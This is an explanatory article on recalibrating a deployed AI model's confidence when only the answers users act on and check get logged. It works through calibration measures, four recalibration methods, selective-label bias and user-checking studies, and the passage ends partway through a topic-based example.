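# Recalibrating a deployed model's confidence when only acted-upon answers are checked

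## What is confidence recalibration, and what does a feedback log record?

Confidence recalibration corrects the scores that a trained AI model attaches to its answers, so that they match how often the answers are right. For example, a model may attach a confidence of 0.9 to answers that are right only 80% of the time. The operator (whoever runs the deployed model) gathers past answers with verdicts on whether each was right, then fits a function called a recalibrator. The recalibrator converts the model's original score, called the raw confidence, into a corrected one without changing the model.

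Recalibrating a model requires verdicts on whether its answers were right. Grading answers by hand costs money, but a deployed assistant also yields verdicts through ordinary use. When a user acts on an answer and finds out whether it was right, the result goes into a feedback log. Users rarely check answers they throw away, so the log holds a selected sample. The question is when a recalibrator fitted to such a log gives wrong confidences for the model's answers as a whole, in which direction, and by how much. A second question is how recalibration affects later feedback, since users see the corrected confidence and may change which answers they check.

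### Calibration and its measurement

Let *s* stand for raw confidence and *Y* for correctness, with *Y* = 1 for a right answer and *Y* = 0 for a wrong one. A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives at confidence *p*, a share *p* are right:

P(*Y* = 1 | *s* = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* between 0 and 1.

Calibration is a fairly modest property of groups of answers. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.66, and was right 66% of the time, would be calibrated but would not help anyone tell good answers from bad. Calibration does offer a guarantee to people who act on the confidence. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) says they have no surprises, because their average loss equals the loss the confidence led them to expect, and no regrets, because no other way of using the same confidence would have done better.

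Raw confidence seldom matches the true success rate. Operators of language models can compute it from the probabilities the model gave to each token (word fragment) of its output, or ask the model afterwards whether its answer is true and use the probability it gives to "True". They can also ask the model to state a number, or sample several answers and count how many agree. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, compared token-based scores on mathematical word problems with five open-weight models. Scores from the final answer's tokens alone were especially overconfident. Scores averaged over the whole chain of reasoning were closer to the true success rate for every combination of model and dataset, although the difference was sometimes within the statistical error.

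The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts answers into bins by raw confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |share rightₘ − average confidenceₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m* and *n* the number in all. An invented case with 1,000 answers and three bins:

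| Bin | Answers | Average raw confidence | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 200 | 0.30 | 80 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 300 | 0.60 | 180 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 500 | 0.90 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.07, but this figure depends on the bins. If all 1,000 answers go into one bin, the average confidence is 0.69 and the fraction right is 0.66, so the ECE is only 0.03, because the underconfidence at the bottom cancels part of the overconfidence at the top. Gopalan and colleagues note that no finite sample is enough to estimate the error without some restriction such as binning. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) therefore rank the methods in *CalArena*, a benchmark of recalibration methods, by the Brier score instead, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome.

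### Four common recalibrators

All four methods need a set of labelled answers that the model did not train on.

Histogram binning is the simplest method. The operator divides the range of *s* into bins and replaces every score in a bin with the share of right answers in that bin. In the table above, 0.90 becomes 0.80 and 0.30 becomes 0.40. A bin without labelled answers needs a fallback value, and the *CalArena* software uses the overall share of right answers.

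Isotonic regression determines the bins from the data. It fits the step function with the smallest squared error among those that never give a higher raw confidence a lower corrected one. The standard algorithm sorts the answers by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the group with the higher score has the lower accuracy. Suppose 100 answers at each of the scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 include 50, 64 and 58 correct ones. Accuracy falls between 0.6 and 0.7, so the algorithm pools those two groups and corrects both scores to 122/200 = 0.61.

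Platt scaling and temperature scaling fit a smooth curve. Both work on the log-odds of the raw confidence, *z* = log(*s* / (1 − *s*)), and turn the result back into a probability with the function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ):

Platt scaling: corrected confidence = σ(*az* + *b*)

Temperature scaling: corrected confidence = σ(*z* / *T*)

The operator chooses *a* and *b* for Platt scaling, or *T* for temperature scaling, to minimise the log loss on the labelled answers. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the curve assigned to the actual outcome, summed over those answers. A temperature *T* above 1 pulls confidences towards one half. With *T* = 2, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75, because odds of 9 to 1 shrink to their square root, 3 to 1. Temperature scaling leaves a confidence of 0.5 unchanged because its log-odds are zero, but Platt scaling can move it because *b* shifts all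 the log-odds by the same amount. For example, *b* = 0.85 raises 0.5 to 0.70.

The methods work well under the conditions they were made for. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) introduced temperature scaling for recalibration in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, and used it to cut the ECE of one image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%. Berta and colleagues ran nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data and found that smooth curves beat binning, with Platt scaling on the log-odds among the three best methods for yes-or-no problems. Their benchmark did not include language models. Ma and colleagues did test language models, and found that Platt scaling and isotonic regression both substantially reduced calibration error when fitted and tested on problems from the same dataset. Isotonic regression often did so with as few as 50 labelled examples. Corrections fitted on one dataset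 or model carried over unevenly to others.

If 50 labels can be enough, a busy assistant's log has more than enough. The more important condition, which Guo and colleagues state, is that the answers used for fitting must come from the same distribution as later answers. Each of the four methods estimates how often answers at a given score are right *among the answers with labels*. That rate may differ from the rate among all answers, depending on how answers came to be labeled.

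### From shown to logged

Suppose a programmer asks an assistant why a script fails, and the assistant proposes a fix with raw confidence 0.6. The operator can log the question, the answer, the confidence, and features such as the topic or the length of the reply. The programmer reads the fix and either applies it or drops it. A programmer who applies it may run the script to see whether it works, or may move on without checking. *Y* enters the log only if the programmer finds out whether the fix worked and leaves a trace of the result that the operator can read, such as a passing test in the same session.

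Let *O* = 1 if the answer got through all these stages and its label was observed, and *O* = 0 otherwise. The notation follows *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026), which describes a similar sequence for lending. A lender publishes a model, applicants respond to it, the lender scores each applicant and accepts those above a threshold, and only the accepted ones reveal whether they repay. With an assistant, the user accepts or rejects the answer after reading it, and may know things about the subject that the log does not record.

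An answer is checked if a user acted on it and found out whether it was correct, and the operator logged the result. An answer is discarded if the user did not act on it. Users act on some answers but never verify them. These answers also have *O* = 0, but the example below leaves them out. It also assumes that the logged verdicts are true, though a passing test does not guarantee this.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at raw confidence 0.6, and 600 of them are right. The model is calibrated at this level and needs no correction. Users act on and check 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones.

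| | Right (*Y* = 1) | Wrong (*Y* = 0) | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked (*O* = 1) | 480 | 160 | 640 | 75% |
| Discarded (*O* = 0) | 120 | 240 | 360 | 33% |
| All answers | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 60% |

The operator knows every number in the first row but only the total, 360, in the second, and so cannot fill in the third. Histogram binning on this log would replace a correct confidence of 0.6 with 0.75. The checking ratio is the chance that a right answer is checked divided by the chance that a wrong answer at the same confidence is checked. Here it is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2.

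### Selective labels

Labels in this situation are called selective because a decision determines whether anyone observes the true outcome. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used bail as their main example in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A court learns whether a defendant will fail to return only if the judge releases the defendant. Similarly, a bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans.

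De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that a model trained on such records estimates how likely an outcome is for people whom a human expert selected by predicting that outcome. Its users want to know how likely the outcome is for any given person. Similarly, we want to know how often the assistant's answers at 0.6 confidence are right, but the log only shows how often they are right when a user thought them worth acting on. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the general problem as having evaluation data that come from the same decision system one wants to improve.

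A discarded answer is still right or wrong, so the operator can pay someone to grade it. This differs from bail, where a detained defendant has no court date to miss, so the outcome never occurs. Medical diagnosis, which Valdrighi and colleagues list among their cases, is the closer parallel, because a patient whom nobody tests still has the disease or does not.

### Three ways for labels to go missing

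Ulichney and Coston (2026) point out in *Beyond the Training Distribution* that selective labels are a special case of missing data. Statisticians classify missing data by what the chance of a value being missing depends on. For an assistant, the relevant quantity is the checking probability, the chance that an answer with given logged features *X*, including raw confidence, is checked.

Labels are missing completely at random if every answer has the same checking probability, whatever its features and whether or not it is right. This would happen if users checked every answer and a faulty server then lost 36% of the verdicts at random. The 640 remaining labels would include about 384 right answers, or 60%, so the recalibrator would leave a confidence of 0.6 unchanged.

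Labels are missing at random if, given the logged features, the probability that an answer is checked does not depend on whether it is correct: P(*O* = 1 | *X*, *Y*) = P(*O* = 1 | *X*). The name misleads many people because the checked and unchecked answers can still differ a great deal overall. Suppose 550 of the 1,000 answers are about code, 450 of them right, and 450 are about travel, 150 of them right. Users run every piece of code and check one in five travel answers, regardless of quality. The log then holds 450 right and 100 wrong answers about code, and 30 right and 60 wrong answers about travel, for the same totals as in the table, 480 right and 160 wrong. But an operator who has logged the topic can see that a third of the checked travel answers are right. The 360 unchecked answers are all about travel, so the operator can apply that rate to them and recover the missing counts of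 120 right and 240 wrong.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) states this same condition for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of a language model, with automatically detected topics as the features, and calls it a strong assumption. The correction also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of answer has a nonzero chance of being checked. If users had never checked travel answers, there would have been no rate to apply to them. De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt that overlap holds where experts decide consistently, since some defendants are ineligible for bail under any judge.

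Labels are missing not at random if correctness still affects the probability of checking among answers with identical logged features. For example, two users ask for the date of a treaty. One half remembers the right century and drops an answer that falls outside it. The other gets the right date and puts it in an essay, where an editor confirms it. If all 1,000 answers are of this kind, and nothing in the log separates the dropped ones from the rest, the same table arises and the operator has no topic to sort by. The selection can also favor wrong answers. Morandi and Viswanathan assume that dissatisfied users are more likely to leave a rating, which would over-represent wrong answers in a log of ratings, whereas a log of acted-upon answers over-represents right ones.

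*What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) traces the term "missing at random" to a 1976 paper by the statistician Donald Rubin and shows that later authors used it for two different conditions. Rubin's condition concerns only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred. The stronger condition, which the formula above expresses, covers every pattern that could have occurred. An operator who refits the recalibrator on each month's log needs the stronger condition.

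No analysis of the log alone can settle whether labels are missing at random. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*, call the assumption fundamentally untestable because it concerns values nobody recorded. They advise researchers to argue from knowledge of how the records were made. They give body mass index as a doubtful case, because a doctor can see that a patient is overweight and is then more likely to weigh them. Similarly, a user who can see that an answer is wrong may be less likely to act on it. In the travel example, the operator's log would look the same if users had dropped the answers they knew to be bad and only 40 of the 360 unchecked answers were right.

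## Which AI answers do users act on and check?

The checking rates in the running example, 80% for right answers and 40% for wrong ones, are hypothetical. To measure them in a real product, an operator would have to know what users did with each answer and whether the answer was right, even for the ones users discarded. Studies of deployed tools mostly cover what users did. They indicate roughly how many answers will go unlabelled, and sometimes whether right or wrong answers will be overrepresented in a log.

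### Acceptance in code editors

Code editors keep unusually full records because they can log every suggestion they show and whether the programmer accepted it. In *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?*, Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2025) used such records to test Platt scaling. (An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with other programming tools built in.) They gathered 24,767,961 code completions shown on 759,983 devices between January and July 2025. Programmers accepted 26% of the completions and dismissed the rest.

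Raw confidence was the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its suggestion. To recalibrate it, the researchers hid a span of lines in each of 20,039 code samples, had the model fill the gap, and scored the result from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched the hidden original. They fitted the recalibrator, Platt scaling, to those scores and used the logs only to test it.

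The results include a Brier skill score, which compares the predictions' Brier score with the score from always guessing the average acceptance rate. A skill score of zero means the predictions are no better than that guess, and a negative one means they are worse.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.301 | 0.300 | −0.558 |
| One recalibrator for everyone | 0.092 | 0.195 | −0.015 |
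| One per programmer (average) | 0.066 | 0.166 | 0.020 |
| One per programmer and project (average) | 0.068 | 0.165 | 0.013 |

Platt scaling removed more than two thirds of the calibration error, but the corrected confidence still predicted acceptance slightly less well than predicting 26% for every suggestion. A perfectly calibrated score can't do worse than that constant guess, so the remaining calibration error must have outweighed any information the confidence gave about acceptance. Using separate recalibrators for Java, Python and Kotlin didn't consistently improve the results.

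The personal recalibrators started from the general one, and the researchers refitted them as each programmer accepted or dismissed more suggestions. They tested each recalibrator only on records not yet used to fit it. The skill score averaged 0.009 for the least active programmers and 0.024 for the most active. These gains are small, and the standard deviation across all programmers was 0.107. For programmer and project pairs with little activity, a separate recalibrator made the confidence estimates worse, with a skill score of −0.040.

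In all these figures, the label is how much of a suggestion survives in the programmer's code, not whether the suggestion is correct. The researchers rounded this label to 0 or 1 because partial acceptance was very rare. Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge that a programmer may discard a correct suggestion after thinking of a better one, or accept a faulty one and fix it later.

Using acceptance as the label leaves no suggestion unlabelled, since the programmer either accepts or dismisses each one shown. But the confidence then estimates how likely users are to accept an answer, not how likely it is to be right. In the running example, users act on 640 of the 1,000 answers, so a recalibrator fitted to acceptance would turn 0.6 into 0.64. If the same users became half as likely to act on any answer, right or wrong, acceptance would fall to 32% and the recalibrated confidence would fall with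 it, although 60% of all answers and 75% of those acted upon would still be right.

People differ in how readily they accept AI answers. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 66,329 suggestions at a large technology company and found that a developer's past acceptance rate was among the best predictors of whether they would accept the next suggestion. They used this to build a filter that could hide suggestions the developer would probably reject. The company already ran a simpler filter. Such filters add a stage of selection before the user sees anything, so hidden suggestions are never accepted or checked.

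### Accepting first and inspecting later

Programmers sometimes accept a code suggestion before judging it. In *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), 21 programmers completed tasks with GitHub Copilot, then watched recordings of their sessions and labeled what they had been doing at each moment. They accepted about a third of suggestions overall, but 98% of those they had decided to think about later. A tool that offers code line by line encourages this, because the first line may make no sense until the last one appears. The programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted without checking, compared with 18% of those they had verified first.

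The study is small and the 2022 version of Copilot is out of date, but later work has found similar habits. *Cracking CodeWhisperer*, a study of Amazon's coding assistant, describes participants in 2025 accepting suggestions they may not have needed because these resembled what they were about to write. Mozannar and colleagues recommend counting only suggestions that are still in the code after, for instance, ten minutes.

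Survival also has problems as a label. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents (AI systems that edit files and run commands) from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Of the code the agents produced, 59.4% survived into the developers' commits, the changes they saved to the project. The share was 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the committed code and 55.9% where human and agent both contributed.

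The agents may have done better work in the sessions where they wrote almost all the code, or the developers may have looked less closely. The security results support the second explanation. A code scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in commits written almost entirely by the agent, compared with 0.15 in the shared ones. Survival was higher where the code had more new vulnerabilities per line, so an operator who treated survival as correctness would have misjudged which sessions went well.

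### How often users check

Programmers say they check much of the code that AI writes, but logs can't always capture these checks. *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports a 2026 survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. In it, 52% said they carefully review most or all of the code, and half agreed that they sometimes approve code they do not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long. To check the code, 56% inspect the changed lines and 38% rely on automated tests. A developer who reads the code and is satisfied may leave no verdict in the log.

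Users who distrust AI output do not reliably check it. According to Okuneva, a marketing manager at Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, 96% of developers in the company's survey did not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% always verified it before committing it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve the agents' actions, such as running commands, without close review. So did developers who knew of security or privacy incidents: 70% of them often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no incidents or concerns. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents.

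*How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) reports that developers were more likely to accept suggestions when a task felt either highly familiar or highly unfamiliar. Developers who find a task familiar can probably tell good suggestions from bad ones, while those who find it unfamiliar may have to accept suggestions they can't judge. The two groups could have the same acceptance rate but quite different checking ratios.

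People who use chatbots seem to check less. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT had the highest engagement of the systems compared, but participants hovered over its references only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. Satisfaction was still high. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) found that 52% of respondents never or rarely clicked the sources in a human-resources assistant used at a multinational company. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it.

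Respondents in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) most often checked AI answers to confirm the facts for themselves (58.5%) or before passing them on to someone else (52.2%). The answers they check therefore probably differ in subject and importance from those they do not check.

Much of users' checking happens where the operator can't see it. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with its model Claude from one week in January 2026. When Claude produced something such as a document or an app, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts in the conversation and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. As Anthropic points out, they may have run the app or shown the draft to a colleague instead, and neither check would add a label to the conversation log.

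### Ratings and complaints

Rating buttons would avoid this problem if people used them. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in another paper called *Reading Between the Lines*, counted ratings in a coding chat that Google runs for its staff. Over nine weeks, 372 developers had about 6,300 conversations with it, totaling about 36,000 turns. They clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on 0.6% of turns, and 2% of conversations contained a rating.

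The feedback rate can be higher. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial of an AI agent for clinical genomics in which the researchers asked participants for feedback and received 96 submissions for 111 conversations. But few operators can ask every user for feedback.

Nam and colleagues also had a language model judge the mood of each message that followed an AI reply. About 7% of all turns were negative and 1% positive. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found a similar pattern in public collections of chatbot conversations, where later user messages often contained negative feedback but rarely praise. Users have little reason to write again once their problem is solved, which may explain why praise is rare.

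Thumbs ratings can be biased in the opposite direction. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that about three quarters of the ratings users gave Claude in October and November 2024 were positive, but warns that the people who rate are self-selected. This figure alone doesn't show whether the ratings over-represent good or bad answers. They would over-represent bad ones if users were happy with 90% of all Claude's answers, and good ones if users were happy with 60%.

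A rating may also have little to do with whether the answer is right. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) compared expert verdicts with participants' ratings of answers about abuse carried out through phones and other technology. The ratings did not differ significantly between answers the experts judged perfect and those they judged imperfect.

### Two selections in opposite directions

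A log of acted-upon answers over-represents correct ones when users can tell which answers are right before they act. This is clearest with coding tools, especially where developers read a change before accepting it and then run tests. It also happens with assistants that specialists use in their own field. The checking ratio is then above 1, as in the running example. The next section gives a formula for the resulting error.

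The effect depends on what users know. When Anthropic asked 129 participants in its Claude Academy how they check Claude's work, the biggest barrier to checking was a lack of expertise in the subject. The interface can also weaken users' judgement. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested ways of helping people check data that an AI had extracted from documents, and participants who saw explanations written by a language model were less likely to detect errors. But users who can't tell right answers from wrong ones may produce a less biased log. If they act on both equally often, and later learn the truth about both equally often, the checking ratio is 1.

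The opposite selection occurs when developers learn about errors mainly from complaints, as with general chatbots and customer-service assistants that have a button for reporting a problem. Wrong answers are then overrepresented in the log. Suppose users report 30% of the 400 wrong answers in the running example and confirm 5% of the 600 right ones. The log then holds 120 wrong answers and 30 right ones, so a recalibrator fitted to it would lower a well-calibrated confidence of 0.6 to 0.2.

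An operator might instead count every answer without a complaint as right. That gives 880 right answers out of 1,000 and raises the confidence to 0.88. The same complaints can therefore raise or lower the confidence, depending on how the operator treats silence. Treating silence as success is risky because users miss errors. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) has a category for conversations in which the AI's output was wrong or inadequate and the user did not react to the problem, and may even have thanked the AI.

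### Sending only doubtful answers to review

In some systems the operator decides which answers get checked. Suppose a company uses a model to read invoices, sends every answer with a confidence below 2/3 to a human reviewer, and accepts the rest unread. Its log of checked answers then contains only the ones that looked bad, which tend to be missing from logs that depend on users choosing what to check.

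The reviewer grades everything in the queue, so the labels are missing at random given the confidence. Overlap fails because nobody checks answers above the threshold.

In the invented table from the previous section, 200 answers have confidence 0.30, 300 have 0.60 and 500 have 0.90. The reviewer would find that 40% of the first group and 60% of the second are right, but would never see the third group, of which 80% are right. Histogram binning with the *CalArena* fallback would give the third group a confidence of 0.52, the share of all reviewed answers that are right. Isotonic regression would give 0.60 if it extends its last step, and Platt scaling would give about 0.83 by continuing its curve. Platt scaling comes close to the truth only because these invented numbers happen to lie near such a curve, and the company would have no labels from the third group to check which estimate is best.

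### How often are discarded answers right?

The running example assumes that two thirds of discarded answers are wrong. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) provides partial evidence from 88,011 code changes that AI reviewers proposed in 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of them. The researchers took a random sample of 383 unadopted suggestions that had drawn a reply and sorted them by the reason they were not adopted. Only 28.7% were incorrect. Developers had applied a different fix in 24.0% of cases and preferred another implementation or style in 10.2%. Another 16.4% were unnecessary or concerned issues that someone had already dealt with.

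The cases with a different fix are hard to classify because the original suggestion might have worked too. Suppose the discarded answers in the running example were wrong as often as these suggestions. If only the incorrect suggestions count as wrong, about 74% of all 1,000 answers would be right, which is close to the log's 75%. If the cases with a different fix also count as wrong, 65% would be right. Code-review suggestions differ from answers at confidence 0.6, so these figures only illustrate how much the overall accuracy depends on the discarded group.

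The sample also isn't typical of discarded suggestions in general. At least 85% of the reviews started by AI agents ended after the first comment, so the sample could not include most suggestions that developers ignored without replying. The reasons came from developers' replies, and developers can be wrong about whether a suggestion would have worked.

Whole sessions can also be missing from the log. A language model rated the logged sessions in *SWE-chat* at 73.2 out of 100 on average. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if abandoned, unlogged sessions made up 10% of all sessions and each scored zero, the average would be 65.9. If they made up 30%, it would be 51.2.

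Estimating the checking ratio requires the raw confidence, the user's decision and an independent verdict for the same answers. Koohestani and colleagues had confidence and decisions for almost 25 million suggestions, but no verdicts. Zhong and colleagues had decisions, and some evidence about correctness where developers replied. The study of technology-facilitated abuse had expert verdicts, but ratings instead of decisions. If graders audited a random sample from a log like Koohestani and colleagues', they would supply the missing verdicts, including verdicts on answers that users had discarded.

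## When does a recalibrator fitted to checked answers become miscalibrated?

A recalibrator fitted to checked answers is also correct for all answers at a given raw confidence if users check right and wrong answers with that confidence at the same rate. If the rates differ, Bayes' rule gives the error from their ratio. Why users check some answers and not others also matters, because the operator can correct for some kinds of selection using only the log. Users may choose based on the displayed confidence, information the operator also logs (such as the topic), or their own knowledge.

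### The log-odds shift

Let *p* be the share of all answers at raw confidence *s* that are right, and *q* the share of checked answers at *s* that are right. By Bayes' rule:

*q* = P(*O* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *s*) × *p* / P(*O* = 1 | *s*)

1 − *q* = P(*O* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *s*) × (1 − *p*) / P(*O* = 1 | *s*)

Dividing the top line by the bottom one cancels the overall chance of being checked and leaves the checking ratio, *r*:

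*q* / (1 − *q*) = *r* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

In logarithms:

log-odds among checked answers = true log-odds + log *r*

In the running example, the true odds at confidence 0.6 are 600 to 400, or 1.5. The checking ratio is 2, so the odds in the log are 3, which is a probability of 0.75. The checking rates affect these odds only through their ratio. If users checked 8% of right answers and 4% of wrong ones, the log would hold a tenth as many labels, but 75% of them would still be right. Collecting more labels doesn't correct the estimate. Going from 640 checked answers to 64,000 cuts the standard error of the share right from about 1.7 percentage points to about 0.17, but the estimate still centres on 0.75.

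A constant ratio shifts the log-odds equally at every confidence. The shift in probability is largest near the middle:

| True share right | Share right in the log, ratio 2 | Share right in the log, ratio ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

With a ratio of 2, the error peaks at 17 points, when the true share is 0.41. For a ratio of *r*, the maximum error is (√*r* − 1) / (√*r* + 1), so with a ratio of 4, a true share of one third can appear as two thirds.

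A ratio above 1 makes a calibrated model look underconfident, because more of the checked answers are right than its confidence implies, so the recalibrator raises the confidence. A ratio below 1 makes the same model look overconfident, and the recalibrator lowers it. The complaints log in the previous section had a ratio of 1/6, which is why a confidence of 0.6 fell to 0.2. Selection can also hide real miscalibration. If a model gives a raw confidence of 0.75 to answers that are right 60% of the time, a ratio of 2 makes 75% of the checked ones right, so the model looks calibrated.

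The ratio depends on how well users spot errors. If they discard a share *d* of the wrong answers and a share *f* of the right ones, and check everything else, the ratio is (1 − *f*) / (1 − *d*). In the running example, they discard 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, so the ratio is 2. If they discarded 90% of wrong answers and still 20% of right ones, the ratio would be 8, and a recalibrator fitted to the log would turn a confidence of 0.6 into 0.92.

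Acting on an answer is only one stage of checking, and the ratios of successive stages multiply. If users act on 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and the log then records every failure but only half the successes, 40% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones are checked overall. The ratio is then 1, and the log gives the correct 0.6. An operator could not rely on this, because the log would not show that the two biases had cancelled.

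### How each recalibrator responds to the shift

Histogram binning and isotonic regression reproduce the shares of correct answers in the log, so their outputs include the full shift. Platt scaling's outputs do too if the checking ratio is the same at every confidence. Platt scaling is a logistic regression with one input, and *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) includes a theorem that covers logistic regression when the chance of being sampled depends on the outcome. The intercept moves by the logarithm of the ratio of the two sampling rates, and the slopes stay the same. A ratio of 2 therefore adds log 2, about 0.69, to Platt scaling's intercept *b* and leaves its slope *a* unchanged. An operator who knew the ratio could correct the shift by subtracting the ratio's logarithm from *b*.

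The theorem assumes that the true log-odds are linear in the inputs. If they are not, selection on the outcome can distort the slopes as well. *Local case-control sampling* (2013) gives an example with two inputs, eating oatmeal and family history, whose interaction the fitted model leaves out. The coefficient for oatmeal is 1.4 in the full population but −0.83 in a sample drawn according to the outcome. The sign can't flip like this in Platt scaling as long as accuracy rises with raw confidence, because there is only one input, but the fitted slope can still be too steep or too flat.

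The slope also changes if the checking ratio varies with confidence. Users might examine answers at 0.3 closely, with a ratio of 4, and act on answers at 0.9 without examining them, with a ratio of 1. If the model is calibrated, 63% of its checked answers at 0.3 and 90% at 0.9 would then be correct. A log-odds line through those two points has a slope of about 0.54 instead of 1, so the recalibrator raises low confidences a lot and barely changes high ones.

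Temperature scaling behaves differently from Platt scaling because it cannot change a confidence of 0.5. If a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers at each of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and users check 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones at every level, Platt scaling changes the confidences to 0.46, 0.75 and 0.95. The temperature that minimises the log loss is about 0.90, which gives 0.28, 0.61 and 0.92, much closer to the true accuracies. A single temperature can't raise confidences on both sides of 0.5, so the answers at 0.3 limit how far the others rise. If the log contains only the answers at 0.6 and 0.9, the best temperature falls to about 0.67, which gives 0.65 and 0.96. Temperature scaling therefore limits the bias only when the log has enough scores below 0.5.

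### Users who go by the confidence alone

Some users may decide which answers to rely on from the displayed confidence alone. Right and wrong answers with the same confidence are then equally likely to be checked, so the ratio is 1. Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026) call this score-only selection in *Lost in the Funnel*. They prove that a calibrated score stays calibrated on a selected subset if and only if selection is uncorrelated with correctness among items with the same score. Selection that depends only on the score and chance meets this condition.

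A binned estimate is therefore unbiased wherever there are labels, if the bins are narrow. Wide bins can bring back a small bias. For example, suppose a bin holds 500 answers with confidence 0.55 and 500 with confidence 0.65, all calibrated, so 60% are right. If users check 20% of the lower group and 80% of the upper one, 63% of the checked answers are right.

Ranges of confidence with no labels are a bigger problem. In the previous section's invoice example, the high-confidence answers had no labels. When users rely on the model's confidence to decide which answers to act on, they leave the low-confidence answers unchecked instead.

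Take a model whose answers at raw confidence 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75 are right 80%, 75% and 70% of the time. Users check equal numbers at these three levels and ignore anything lower. At 0.55 and 0.35, where there are no labels, the answers are right only 30% and 10% of the time. A straight line in log-odds through the points at 0.95 and 0.75, which is close to what Platt scaling would fit, has a slope of 0.29 and an intercept of 0.53. The four methods extrapolate as follows:

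| Method | At raw 0.55 (truth 0.30) | At raw 0.35 (truth 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Histogram binning, falling back on the overall share right | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Isotonic regression, extending its lowest step | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Platt scaling | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Temperature scaling (*T* ≈ 1.8) | 0.53 | 0.42 |

All four recalibrators give estimates that are far too high, and most do worse than no correction. The three labelled groups differ little in accuracy, so they give no sign that accuracy falls sharply at lower scores. Temperature scaling does best because it pulls scores towards one half, which is nearer the true accuracy here than 0.7 is. The order could change with other numbers, and Platt scaling came closest in the invoice example. Berta and colleagues found that smooth curves had an advantage over binning, but they tested each method on data like the data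 used to fit it, so their finding can't be used to rank the methods here. Histogram binning does make the gap in the labels easy to notice, because an empty bin has no estimate of its own, while a smooth curve gives a plausible number everywhere.

A few labels at the low end would be enough for the flexible methods but not for Platt scaling. Suppose the model gives 1,000 answers at each of the five confidence levels, and users check all the answers at the top three levels and 5% of those at the bottom two. The two low bins then hold 50 labels each, enough to estimate their accuracies of 30% and 10% to within about 6 and 4 points (one standard error). Platt scaling still assigns these bins confidences of 0.56 and 0.45, because the 3,000 labels at the top outweigh the 100 at the bottom. If users had checked all 5,000 answers, it would have assigned 0.33 and 0.17. The labels here are missing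 at random and overlap holds, but Platt scaling fits a straight line, which cannot match all five points, so where it fits well depends on where the labels are.

### Users who check some topics more than others

In the next example, how often users check an answer depends on its topic. At one level of raw confidence, a model gives 500 answers on topic A and 500 on topic B. On topic A, 90% of the answers are right, and users check 80% of the 500. On topic B, 50% are right, and users check 20% of the 500. Within each topic, users check right and wrong answers equally often.

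| | Answers | Right | Checked | Checked and right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 500 | 450 | 400 | 360 |
| Topic B | 500 | 250 | 100 | 50 |
| Both | 1,000 | 700 | 500 | 410 |

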